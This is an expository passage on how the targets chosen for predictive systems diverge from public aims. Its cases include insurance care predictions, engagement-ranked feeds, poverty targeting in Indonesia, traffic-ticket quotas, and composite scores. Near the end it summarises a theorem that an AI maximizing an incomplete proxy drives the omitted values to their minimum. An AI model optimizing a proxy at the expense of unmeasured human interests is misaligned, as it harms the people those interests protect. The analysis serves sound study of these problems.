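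The angle θ is also different from a correlation. A company's yearly earnings and its share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings can still neglect long-term investment. Gibbons, drawing on George Baker's work, concludes that a good performance measure induces valuable actions, whether or not it correlates closely with value. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes performance measures by how far they distort effort and how much risk they bring.

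### From a worker to a model

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the economics of delegation to AI and notes that human workers bring their own values to a job, whereas developers program an AI system's objectives. The developer of a predictive model chooses *g* directly, and the model is optimized for it as far as the data and the available actions allow.

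Suppose an automated system can choose any combination of actions that keeps *a*₁² + *a*₂² within a fixed limit. If it maximizes the measure, it goes as far as the limit allows in the direction of *g* and achieves a share cos θ of the possible benefit, or 60 percent in the example. The teacher's 36 percent is lower because the school also has to count the teacher's effort against the benefit. But if the angle is more than 90 degrees, the system does harm, and a higher limit leads to more harm, whereas a school in that position would not offer a bonus for high scores.

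A bigger difference is who suffers from a bad measure. The school in the example wants its pupils to learn, so it has a reason to correct a reward that fails them. A developer whose real aim is *g* has no such reason. The public can then use laws, fines and payments to influence the developer, as the school uses the bonus to influence the teacher. LaCroix describes how a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group at the expense of others.

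Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer left out the public's interest by accident. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The calculation is the same whether or not the company knew about those conditions, so investigators need evidence about the people who set it up to tell carelessness from intent.

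### An insurer's predictions of care

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, may produce such evidence. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care, within legal limits on profit, so refusing to cover care usually saves it money unless the patient appeals and wins.

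The nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used a flawed algorithm to deny older patients care. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides discussions about what care a patient may need and does not decide coverage.

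The UnitedHealth lawsuit has advanced in court, but that does not settle whether its allegations are true. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to produce documents about the algorithm. Both writers are critics of the industry, but these developments are matters of court record.

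The most widely repeated figure is the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90 percent of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed. It covers only appealed denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it does not establish the "90% error rate" reported in social media posts. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 10 of the refusals and win 9. If the appeals were decided correctly, anywhere from 9 to 999 of the refusals could be wrongful. The figure would still be damaging if true, because it would show that the first decisions often did not hold up on review. It also fits the incentives of the imaginary insurer, which profits from wrongful refusals as long as few patients contest them.

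Wrongful refusals could have three causes. The algorithm might predict length of care badly. It might predict the average patient well, while staff treat the average as a limit for patients who need longer. Or the company might want to cut spending and use the prediction as a justification. Testing the predictions' accuracy could reveal only the first cause. Internal documents could help identify the other two, particularly if they record how far staff may depart from a prediction and whether managers reward staff for patients' recoveries or for shorter stays.

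Saving money can be a legitimate aim, because taxpayers and members pay for unnecessary nursing-home days and some patients recover better at home. The public would object that the insurer keeps the savings from a refusal while the patient bears most of the consequences if the refusal is a mistake.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people spend more time on their platforms. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, reply or share. Companies can count these actions almost perfectly, so the target has little of the measurement error that affects measures of health need or crime. But as Laufer and colleagues point out, a choice that maximizes engagement may not be best for society.

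A target chosen in the developer's interest may not be the best one for users. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this in an audit of Twitter, conducted in early 2023 and published in 2025. They asked participants about posts from their engagement-ranked feeds and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranked feeds contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, which participants said made them feel worse about the other side. Participants slightly preferred the ranking's selections overall, but not its political posts.

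The researchers also tried ranking posts by whether participants said they wanted to see them. This target reduced the amount of angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have favoured posts that agreed with the participants' own views. People may also describe the reading habits they would like to have instead of the ones they have. The audit covered one platform at one time, and it asked about individual posts instead of having people use a new feed for months.

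Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out the interests of everyone else. For example, a user may enjoy posts that spread false rumours about a neighbour.

### Two definitions of poverty

Wang and colleagues contrast the developer's aims with society's, but a society rarely has a single aim. The people a system affects may disagree with the government, each other, or the critics who speak for them. A large experiment in Indonesia shows how such disagreement can look like a difference in accuracy.

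Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government in 640 villages, taking one neighbourhood of about 54 households from each. The government wanted to give a single payment of about $3 to households below a poverty line of roughly $2 of consumption per person per day. Most poor Indonesians have no verifiable record of income, so it needed another way to find them. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods:

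- Under a *proxy means test*, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its roof, motorbike and schooling. A formula fitted to earlier surveys then predicted consumption.
- Under community targeting, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by placing name cards along a string.
- Under the hybrid method, residents ranked the households first, and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

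The formula is a plain regression that estimates current consumption, so it falls outside the definition of predictive optimization. But the same question about targets applies, because the government had chosen consumption as its measure of poverty.

Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household below the line got nothing or one above it got paid. They also compared each method's ranking of households with three others, based on measured consumption, neighbours' rankings of each other in a confidential survey, and people's ratings of their own poverty. The table gives the approximate results.

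| Method | Error rate | Correlation with consumption | Correlation with neighbours' rankings | Correlation with self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy means test | 30% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Community targeting | 33% | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid | 33% | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The formula did slightly better by the government's standard but clearly worse by the residents'. Its advantage in error rate was only marginally significant and came mostly from households near the poverty line. Simulations of a larger programme found no significant difference in how much the three methods would reduce poverty.

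Residents much preferred the community method. It produced 60 percent fewer complaints, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call it appropriate. People may have liked it partly because they took part, although residents also took part in the hybrid method and were hardly more satisfied with it than with the formula. Participation may do little to raise satisfaction if officials can overrule the result.

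The researchers found no evidence that local leaders steered the money to their relatives. They tested for this by inviting only local leaders to half of the meetings, and the error rate did not change. Leaders and their relatives were also less likely to receive money under community targeting than under the formula. Tiredness reduced accuracy, since the meetings ranked households more accurately at the start than at the end.

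The residents' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed. The residents also seem to have had a different idea of poverty, which gave more weight to a household's ability to earn and to cope with bad luck. Among households with the same consumption per person, they considered widows poorer and people with well-connected relatives richer. Each of these judgments counts as an error if it moves a household across the government's line.

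The experiment is a limited guide to larger decisions. Three dollars was little more than a day's wage, and leaders might try harder to capture a bigger payment or learn to do so over time. The residents also agreed with each other more than a whole country would. For example, evening meetings and daytime meetings, which more women attended, produced similar rankings. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the case for overruling the residents is not obviously strong enough. A taxpayer elsewhere in Indonesia could reasonably answer that the national government should define who is poor because it pays for the programme.

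### Who should settle the aim

Some researchers want the people a system affects to help choose its target. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They identify decisions throughout a model's development that people could make collectively in the developer's place, such as whether to build the system at all, which data and labels to use, and what the model should optimize.

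Their approach also treats a finished AI system as a kind of voting rule, which takes in people's preferences and produces an outcome. Researchers can then check whether the system meets formal requirements, such as never choosing an option when everyone prefers another.

Voting does not always produce a clear answer. Suppose three equally large groups have to choose a target for a care-management programme:

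| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Illness | Expected benefit | Avoidable costs |
| Doctors | Expected benefit | Avoidable costs | Illness |
| Taxpayers | Avoidable costs | Illness | Expected benefit |

One majority would rather predict illness than expected benefit, another would rather predict expected benefit than avoidable costs, and a third would rather predict avoidable costs than illness. Whichever target wins, two of the three groups would have preferred the same alternative. The target then depends on the voting procedure, which somebody has to choose.

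Somebody also has to decide who votes and how much each group's vote counts. Bachmann and colleagues want these questions settled democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They include the general public among those affected and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack technical knowledge. Their framework is for describing and comparing procedures, not recommending one, and they have not tried any with real participants.

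One objection is that elected bodies already exist to settle public aims, and a developer has no authority to replace them with its own panel. Voters can't remove the participants a company chooses, as they can legislators. In the United States, government rules must also have a rational basis, while private companies have no general duty to meet that standard. The textbook chapter warns that programmers who turn an imprecise policy into software can end up making the policy themselves. If those programmers ran a consultation, more people would share that power, but it would still have no legal basis.

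This objection is strong where a public agency uses the model, as in policing or child welfare. But legislatures usually write in general terms, such as "medically necessary", and rarely choose a target variable. Official approval also doesn't guarantee that people will accept the result. When an earlier Indonesian cash programme used lists that many citizens considered wrong, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. A workable approach would be for elected bodies to set the aim and the agency to publish its proposed target, then hear from the people affected before adopting it. Bachmann and colleagues likewise see collective control as a complement to regulation.

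Private companies are harder to direct, because a law normally limits what they may do without changing what they want. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private operator maximizes profit but must provide a minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency maximizes access within a budget. Both take account of access and money, but the private operator has no reason to exceed the minimum. A legislature that wants more has to raise the minimum, pay the operator for better access, or run the service itself.

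## Traffic enforcement: tickets or safer roads

Wang and colleagues illustrate conflicting aims with a police department that wants speeding tickets while the public wants safer roads. Suppose the department can send one patrol car to one road for an hour each evening, and it has two models that are always right to help it choose. One predicts how many tickets an officer would write per hour on a given road, and the other predicts how many serious crashes the road will have.

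| Road | Tickets per hour | Serious crashes a year without a patrol | Share a patrol would prevent | Crashes prevented a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill Road | 12 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Farm Lane | 2 | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Station Street | 5 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |

The ticket model picks Hill Road, where the speed limit drops at the bottom of a slope and even careful drivers miss the sign. The crash model picks Farm Lane, where most of the drivers who crash are within the limit but skid on a blind bend. A better road surface would help more on Farm Lane than a police officer would.

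The patrol would do the most good on Station Street, where people speed and run red lights after the bars close, but neither model would send it there. Predicting crashes works slightly better than predicting tickets, but it achieves only a quarter of the benefit the patrol could have. To find Station Street, the department would have to estimate how much a patrol changes the number of crashes on each road, just as a child-welfare agency has to estimate how much its services help each family.

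Crash records also depend on past patrols. If the police have patrolled Station Street every evening for years, the records show 2.8 crashes a year there instead of 4, and the crash model will understate the danger of moving the patrol elsewhere. Ticket records depend on the police even more. Officers can often choose between a ticket and a warning, so a road with many tickets may just have strict officers. *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2008) reports that officers in Massachusetts chose the warning in about 46 percent of stops.

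### Tickets and town budgets

Governments may want the money from traffic tickets even if their police departments do not want tickets for their own sake. One Oklahoma town of 870 people collects more than $1 million a year by heavily policing a single block, according to the website NC Rabbit Hole. Extreme cases like this do not show how common the motive is, so economists have studied whether ordinary police forces write more tickets when their governments are short of money.

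Garrett and Wagner's *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009) used annual data on North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. It found that counties issued significantly more tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. The effect was modest. When revenue fell by one percentage point, tickets rose by about 0.32 points the next year as a result, according to Live Science's *Recession Could Spur Traffic Citations*.

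North Carolina is poorly suited to studying a revenue motive for ticketing, because its constitution assigns the net proceeds of fines to county school funds. A county could still benefit if that money reduced what it had to spend on schools itself, but its budget depends less directly on tickets than that of a town that can spend its fines on anything.

In Massachusetts, towns keep half of the money from traffic fines. State law also limits how much they can raise from property tax unless local voters approve more in an "override" referendum. Makowsky and Stratmann used these votes in a separate study of 350 towns, summarized in the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Political Economy at Any Speed*. Where voters had rejected an override, police were 26 percent more likely to fine a driver they had stopped, and 38 percent more likely if the driver came from another state. Drivers from elsewhere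 can't vote against the officials who benefit from the fines.

State troopers patrol the same towns but work for the state, and their fines did not vary with local budgets. This makes it less likely that people drove worse in towns that were short of money, since troopers would have fined them more too.

The Indiana evidence isolates the motive better. Cities there learn how much property tax they may collect only after they have finished their budgets, and some have lost as much as 48 percent of the expected amount. Mughan and Singla compared cities that have their own courts, and so keep a large part of the fines, with cities whose fines go to the county and the state. Unexpected losses led to more tickets only in the cities with their own courts.

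The additional tickets in those cities went to white drivers, and as losses grew, the ticketed drivers had higher incomes and were more likely to pay. For each additional one percent of revenue lost, judges also waited three fewer days before suspending the licence of a driver who had not paid. In Ferguson, Missouri, by contrast, the police targeted Black residents, and federal investigators found in 2015 that the city's focus on revenue shaped its policing. A revenue motive can therefore affect different groups in different places.

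Mughan and Singla recommend that states limit how much ticket money local governments can keep. In their data, a shortage of money alone did not change what the police did.

### Whether more tickets mean fewer crashes

A police force that writes tickets to raise money may still make the roads safer, because drivers who expect a fine have a reason to slow down. This is hard to test because towns with dangerous roads have more crashes and give their police more reason to write tickets, so a simple comparison between towns can make tickets look harmful.

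In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann used the Massachusetts referendums to get around this problem. They reasoned that a budget shortfall leads police to write more tickets but has little other effect on crashes. If crashes fall when a shortfall increases tickets, the tickets are probably the cause. For example, if a shortfall led to 10 more tickets and 1.4 fewer crashes, each ticket would have prevented 0.14 crashes on average. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*.

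The monthly data cover 338 towns from April 2001 to January 2003. The average town had 37 crashes and 83 tickets a month. The table shows how much the results depend on the method.

| Comparison | Change in crashes per 100 extra tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Between towns | +7.4 |
| Within each town over time | −5.5 |
| Within each town, using budget shortfalls as the instrument | −14.3 |

Injuries fell by about 6 for every 100 extra tickets. The results for deaths were inconclusive, which is unsurprising because the average town had about one road death every eight months.

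The estimate is large, implying that doubling the tickets in an average town would prevent about a third of its crashes. It assumes that shortfalls affect crashes only through tickets. A town in financial trouble might neglect its roads, which would increase crashes and hide some of the benefit of tickets. It might also have less traffic, which would exaggerate the benefit. The study accounts for road spending, unemployment and the number of registered vehicles, but these are incomplete measures.

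The instrument also works in a slightly odd way. Each $100,000 that voters approved added about 2 tickets a month, while each $100,000 they refused added only about 0.1, although one would expect refusals to create more pressure for tickets. Approval of a small request was even followed by fewer tickets. Makowsky and Stratmann suggest that a large request is a sign of serious financial trouble, even if voters grant it. That is plausible, but it makes the revenue explanation less straightforward.

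They also report that tickets to drivers under 30 have a much larger effect than tickets in general. This comparison is weaker than it looks because shortfalls raised tickets to drivers of all ages, so an estimate based only on young drivers' tickets also includes the benefit of tickets to older drivers.

Two studies that use different sources of variation suggest that tickets reduce crashes. *Do Traffic Tickets Reduce Motor Vehicle Accidents?* (Luca, 2015) used the sharp rise in Massachusetts tickets during Click It or Ticket, a seat-belt campaign. It found that tickets significantly reduced crashes and nonfatal injuries. An earlier version of the paper found only limited evidence of fewer deaths, according to its abstract in Bakadesuyo's *Do traffic tickets really reduce accidents?*. Such campaigns also include advertising, which may make people drive more carefully.

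The opposite happened in Quebec, where police wrote 61 percent fewer traffic tickets for 21 months as a pressure tactic in a labour dispute. Blais and Gagné, in *The effect on collisions with injuries of a reduction in traffic citations*, estimate that this caused about 184 more collisions with injuries, in which 239 people were hurt or killed. They compared these months with normal ones, so another change at the same time could explain part of the increase. Still, studies of a budget shortfall, a seat-belt campaign and a labour dispute are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

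### Good on average, poor as a target

These studies are evidence against the usual version of the example, in which tickets benefit the police but not the public. But they do not show that a department should maximize tickets.

Suppose the department in the first example gets enough cars to patrol all three roads for an hour every evening. In a year its officers write 6,935 tickets and prevent 1.7 serious crashes. A researcher who compared the town before and after would correctly conclude that crashes fell when the number of tickets rose.

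Now suppose the department has only one car, which patrols Station Street, and the chief starts judging officers by how many tickets they write. The officers move to Hill Road, where they write 2,555 more tickets a year, and the town has one more serious crash. Tickets prevent some crashes on every road in this example, but choosing roads by the number of tickets makes the town less safe. In the incentive model, tickets and safety are partly aligned, so rewarding tickets leads officers to do some useful work but to do it on the wrong roads.

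The same thing can happen within a single shift. Speeding accounted for 39 percent of the Massachusetts tickets, seat belts for 13 percent and failing to stop for 12 percent. A seat-belt ticket may save someone from injury but is unlikely to prevent a crash, and a ticket for driving slightly too fast on an empty road may do neither. If the target is the number of tickets, an officer gets the same credit for each and has the most reason to write the quickest ones. Each additional ticket may also improve safety less, since drivers who have already seen the patrol car slow down whether or not the officer writes another.

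A weakness of this argument is that even the tickets towns wrote because they needed money seem to have prevented crashes. Those are the additional tickets in Makowsky and Stratmann's main estimate, and they are the ones a critic would expect to be useless.

However, the study mostly tested a change in how officers treated the drivers they stopped. Police in financially troubled towns gave more out-of-town drivers a ticket instead of a warning, but the study found no evidence that they stopped more of them. The pressure was also mild, since a town whose voters approved an extra $1 million wrote only about five more tickets a month. The results are therefore good evidence that fines deter bad driving, but they show little about what happens when a department sends its patrols wherever a model predicts the most tickets.

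A department could find out whether ticket counts are a reasonable guide for deployment by recording where and when its officers patrol, then checking whether the patrol hours that produce the most tickets also prevent the most crashes. If they don't, the department can keep fining drivers but should choose which roads to patrol in some other way.

### What happened when states banned quotas

A quota makes the ticket count a target for individual officers by requiring a set number of stops, tickets or arrests in a given period. Supervisors have used quotas to make sure officers work. Critics object that they lead officers to stop and fine people without good reason, and at least 22 American states have banned or restricted quotas.

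*The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) studied 32.6 million traffic stops by the highway patrols of ten states. Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee restricted ticket quotas in 2010 and Illinois did so in 2015, while the other six states had no such law. The study compared the change in ticketing in the four states with the change over the same period in the other six, which removes any trend the two groups share.

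After the quota bans, the share of stops that ended in a ticket rose by five to seven percentage points relative to states without bans, from a base of about 44 percent. If quotas had been producing unnecessary tickets, the bans should have reduced them. Part of the relative increase arose because the share fell slightly in the comparison states. The number of tickets also rose, but estimates of the increase range from 54 to 391 per county per month depending on the statistical method, too wide a range to be informative.

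The bans may have improved policing in another way. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the two states with suitable data, officers found drugs or other contraband three to five more times per thousand stops, compared with about six per thousand in states without bans. Edwards and Rushin take this as a sign that officers used their stops and searches better once they no longer had to meet a quota.

That interpretation is uncertain because the figure is a share of all stops, not of searches. Officers who search more cars will find more contraband even if they are no better at choosing which cars to search. A rise in the share of searches that find contraband would be stronger evidence. Drug finds are also a poor measure of road safety, which is what the public wants from traffic enforcement in the original example.

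In New York City, the researchers examined nearly four million pedestrian stops. The state extended its quota ban to these stops in 2010, but the police kept making them at about the same rate until around 2012, when protests and a federal lawsuit put pressure on the department. A judge in that case had trouble distinguishing the "performance goals" that the department used after the ban from a quota.

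Edwards and Rushin offer several explanations for why the bans did not reduce ticketing:

- Many laws are narrow. Tennessee's forbids judging officers *solely* by their traffic tickets, so a supervisor can still count tickets alongside other things. Illinois lets supervisors count an officer's "points of contact", which include stops and arrests.
- Supervisors may have replaced quotas with something that creates as much pressure, such as posting each officer's totals for colleagues to see. New Jersey prohibited such displays in 2021.
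- A low quota can act as a ceiling. If officers who used to write twenty tickets a month learn that management expects five, they may stop at five, and a ban would then remove their reason to stop.
- Few people enforce the bans, and the penalties are mostly mild.

The study can't show which of these is right. It also doesn't establish how many supervisors in the four states used quotas before the laws changed. If hardly any did, the laws could have had little effect. There were only four changes in the law, three of them in the same year, so some other difference between the two groups of states could also explain the result.

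However, tickets did not fall, so banning a particular target number may not solve the problem. A supervisor who still wants more tickets can ask for them in other ways. Evidence from the Indiana cities suggests that removing the reason for wanting more tickets helps more.

### Crash forecasts and drunk-driving arrests in Tennessee

The Tennessee Highway Patrol has used a model to forecast serious crashes since 2013, to send troopers where and when the risk is highest. Forecasting serious crashes is much closer to the public's goal of safer roads than forecasting tickets would be. But the forecasts only guide where troopers patrol, and supervisors could still judge them by how many tickets they write.

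In October 2025, former troopers Adam Potts and Ashley Smith told the Nashville television station WSMV that the Tennessee Highway Patrol had pressed them to arrest innocent people to meet quotas for arrests for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs (DUI). Moneywise's *Ex-Tennessee troopers blow whistle on DUI quotas* reports that they sometimes worked well-paid overtime shifts devoted to drunk driving, and believed that troopers who made more arrests would keep getting these shifts. Potts said that the grants that paid for the shifts created pressure to "find someone to arrest", according to *THP WHISTLEBLOWERS?*.

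Reporters later obtained charts of arrest totals that the agency had sent to troopers and a 2019 manual that required at least two "contacts" per hour on certain DUI shifts. According to Carscoops, a source at the agency told the reporters that the requirement covered patrol work in general, not DUI arrests. The charts resemble the posted totals that Edwards and Rushin describe as a substitute for quotas, but they do not prove that anyone punished troopers for making few arrests.

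The agency denies having quotas and says troopers use their judgement, making stops based on the violations they see and on public safety. Its own review found no inappropriate arrests, according to WSMV's reporting, quoted in Jalopnik's *41 DUI Arrests Made By One Tennessee State Trooper Dismissed, Investigation Reveals*. A local police chief told Mix 104.1 that arrest quotas are illegal in Tennessee (*Hundreds of DUI arrests in TN ended with no drugs or alcohol*, 2026). The state's quota law, as Edwards and Rushin quote it, covers only traffic citations, so it may not apply to arrests.

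State data show that police in Tennessee have arrested many drivers whose blood later tested clean. The state crime laboratory tested nearly 17,000 blood samples in 2024 and found no alcohol or other intoxicants in 419 of them, about 2.5 percent, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee DUI arrests questioned after hundreds test zero for alcohol*. The Highway Patrol made 180 of these arrests, more than any other agency, Moneywise reports. The state first reported 609 such arrests for 2017 to 2023, then corrected the number to 2,218, according to SlashGear's *State Admits 'Sober DUI' Arrests Are Far More Common Than Claimed* (2026).

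A clean test does not always mean the driver was fit to drive. The laboratory told legislators that blood tests can't detect every substance that impairs driving, and that the result depends partly on when the sample is taken. Officers have to decide at the roadside whether to arrest a driver, months before the result arrives. If they made arrests only when they were certain, they would let some dangerous drivers go.

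The count can also understate mistaken arrests, because it leaves out drivers who had some alcohol in their blood but less than the legal limit. One county dismissed 41 DUI arrests by a single trooper, and 22 of those drivers were below the limit. Only about eight had tested negative for both alcohol and drugs, so most of the 22 would not appear in the state's figure.

Lawsuits have added to the pressure on the agency. In November 2026 it agreed to pay $70,000 to a woman whose blood test showed she had not been drinking, after earlier settling with another driver for $75,000, according to Focal News' *Tennessee Highway Patrol to pay $70,000 to settle lawsuit from sober driver* (2026). The settlements suggest that the state did not expect to win these cases in court, but they don't show why the troopers made the arrests.

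Even a perfect count of mistaken arrests would not show whether there was a quota. The Highway Patrol may top the list only because it makes many arrests across the state. It would be more useful to compare the share of clean tests on grant-funded DUI shifts with the share on ordinary shifts, for the same troopers at similar hours. If troopers were arresting people to keep their overtime, the share should be higher on grant-funded shifts and should rise when a trooper has made fewer arrests than colleagues.

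Like other arrest counts, the number of DUI arrests is an imperfect measure of the offence, and it becomes a worse one if supervisors reward troopers for high counts. Counting only arrests supported by laboratory tests would reduce the incentive to arrest sober people, but troopers might then avoid arresting drivers who seem to be on drugs that the tests miss.

### Why fewer deaths do not prove that the model worked

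Colonel Matt Perry, the head of the Tennessee Highway Patrol, told a state senate committee that the state had 123 fewer road deaths in 2024 than in 2023, according to Citizen Portal's *Highway Patrol credits added troopers, reports fewer traffic fatalities*, a machine-written summary of the hearing. Perry credited additional troopers and more traffic stops, about 620,000 in a year. The introduction of the crash model can't explain a sudden change in 2024, because the agency had been using it for more than a decade by then.

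A fall in the fatality rate (deaths per mile driven) would not be proof either. The rate accounts for changes in how much people drive, but it also depends on car safety, road quality, the weather, seat-belt use and how quickly injured people reach a hospital. To separate the model's effect from these, researchers would at least need to know whether the rate fell further in Tennessee than in similar states without such a model.

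Looking only at the places the model selected can be even more misleading. Suppose every stretch of road in a county averages two serious crashes a year, but by bad luck a few have five this year. If the police patrol those stretches, crashes on each will probably fall to about two next year, a drop of 60 percent, even if the patrols have no effect.

The accuracy of the forecasts is not enough to show whether the patrols prevent crashes. If the model predicts a crash and none happens after a trooper goes there, the forecast may have been wrong or the trooper may have prevented the crash. If the forecasts are accurate even with troopers present, the patrols may be having little effect, as on Farm Lane.

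The agency could test this by randomly assigning some districts to plan patrols with the forecasts and others to use a simple map of past crashes, keeping the number of troopers the same, and comparing serious crashes after a year or two. Deaths would be too rare to give a quick answer in most districts, so the comparison should include serious injuries. Another group of districts could choose patrols by the estimated *reduction* in crashes, which would test whether forecasting crashes is the right task.

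## Why one target cannot hold several aims

Even a police department that wanted only what the public wants would have several aims. It would want to reduce crashes, avoid stopping careful drivers, and keep enough officers free for emergencies. Ranking roads by how many crashes a patrol would prevent would serve only the first aim.

The obvious remedy is a *composite target*, a single score that a developer makes by weighting and adding several outcomes. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. The developer can add up the recorded outcomes and train one model to predict the total, or train a separate model for each outcome and add up the predictions. The paper proves that the two methods give the same scores for ordinary linear regression. With more flexible models, the scores can differ.

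The Allegheny Housing Assessment ranks homeless people for housing services by a score that adds up their predicted chances of three events in the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency-room visits. A ten-point rise in any of these chances raises the score by the same amount, so the formula treats a jail booking and a psychiatric hospital stay as equally important.

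The units matter as much as the weights. If a hospital ranks patients by adding next year's costs in dollars to the number of chronic illnesses, costs will decide almost the whole ranking, because they vary by thousands while the number of illnesses varies by two or three. Watson-Daniels and colleagues put each prediction on a common scale before adding, and they note that the choice of scale affects the results.

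### Compromises that no weighting selects

Suppose a clinic is hiring one doctor and can perfectly predict how each of four candidates will score, from 0 to 10, on medical skill and on communication with patients.

| Candidate | Skill | Communication | Score with 49% weight on skill | Score with 51% weight on skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 10 | 2 | 5.92 | 6.08 |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
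| Farid | 2 | 10 | 6.08 | 5.92 |
| Grace | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options where you cannot improve one aim without loss to another. Dana, Eli and Farid are on it, but Grace is not, because Eli does better on both aims.

No weighted sum of skill and communication will choose Eli, because he always scores 5, while either Dana or Farid scores at least 6 whatever weights the clinic picks. On a graph of the two scores, Eli lies below the straight line from Dana to Farid, and a weighted sum can only select options on or above that line. Yet many clinics would hire Eli over Dana, who can't explain a treatment, or Farid, who can't be trusted to choose one. Multiplying the two scores would put Eli first, with 25 to Dana's and Farid's 20 each.

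The table also shows that moving two percentage points of weight from communication to skill changes the clinic's choice from Farid to Dana, a very different kind of doctor. Nobody at the clinic could say why 51 percent is right and 49 percent is wrong. The near-tie between the two doctors doesn't show that the clinic loses little by choosing either one, because they are almost tied only by the standard of the weighted sum.

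A weighted sum does select a compromise that scores well enough on both aims. If Eli scored 7 on both, equal weights would put Eli first. Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which one target favoured young patients, another favoured old ones, and the group they wanted to reach was mostly middle-aged. Combining the two predictions identified more of that group than using either alone.

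### What a sum of individual scores leaves out

A weighted sum sets no minimum score for either measure. Enough skill can make up for any lack of communication, so a candidate who never speaks to patients could still come first. The clinic can fix this by rejecting everyone who scores below 4 on either measure before it ranks the rest, but then its decision depends on a separate rule as well as the sum.

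A sum with fixed weights also counts the tenth point of skill as much as the first, although extra skill may matter less once a doctor is competent. Developers can allow for this by transforming each outcome before they add it, for example by taking its logarithm, but they have to do so before training. Suppose an aid agency predicts that one family will live on either $1 or $9 a day, with equal chances, and another on $4 for certain. If the agency predicts average consumption and then takes the logarithm, it will rank the first family as better off, because its average is $5. If the agency takes the logarithm of each possible outcome and then averages, it will rank the first family as worse off, equal to a family living on a steady $3.

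Some aims apply to a group as a whole rather than to its individual members. Suppose a hospital is hiring two interpreters. Each week 60 patients need Spanish and 25 need Somali, and one interpreter is enough for either language. Two equally qualified Spanish speakers and two equally qualified Somali speakers apply.

| Hired | Patients served |
| --- | --- |
| Two Spanish speakers | 60 |
| Two Somali speakers | 25 |
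| One of each | 85 |

Suppose a hospital wants to hire one Spanish speaker and one Somali speaker from four applicants, two for each language, who are otherwise identical. Any formula that scores applicants one at a time gives both speakers of a language the same score, so the top two will speak the same language unless all four tie and the hospital draws lots. Better data and different weights cannot help, because an applicant's usefulness depends on who else is hired. A college that wants a varied class has the same problem.

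### When omitted aims share a budget

A composite target may also leave out an aim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the theorem whose conditions Neth disputes. The theorem concerns a machine that maximizes an incomplete objective. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The designer gives the machine a proxy that rises with only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up more of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

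If the machine keeps raising its proxy score until it reaches a stable state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be stable.

This alone doesn't show that the result is bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which they can't. It applies when pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, a condition called *compactness*. The machine then ends at or below any given level of total value, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under some further technical assumptions, compactness holds when, for example, each attribute becomes steadily less valuable relative to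 the resources it uses.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7. Suppose also that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

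| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
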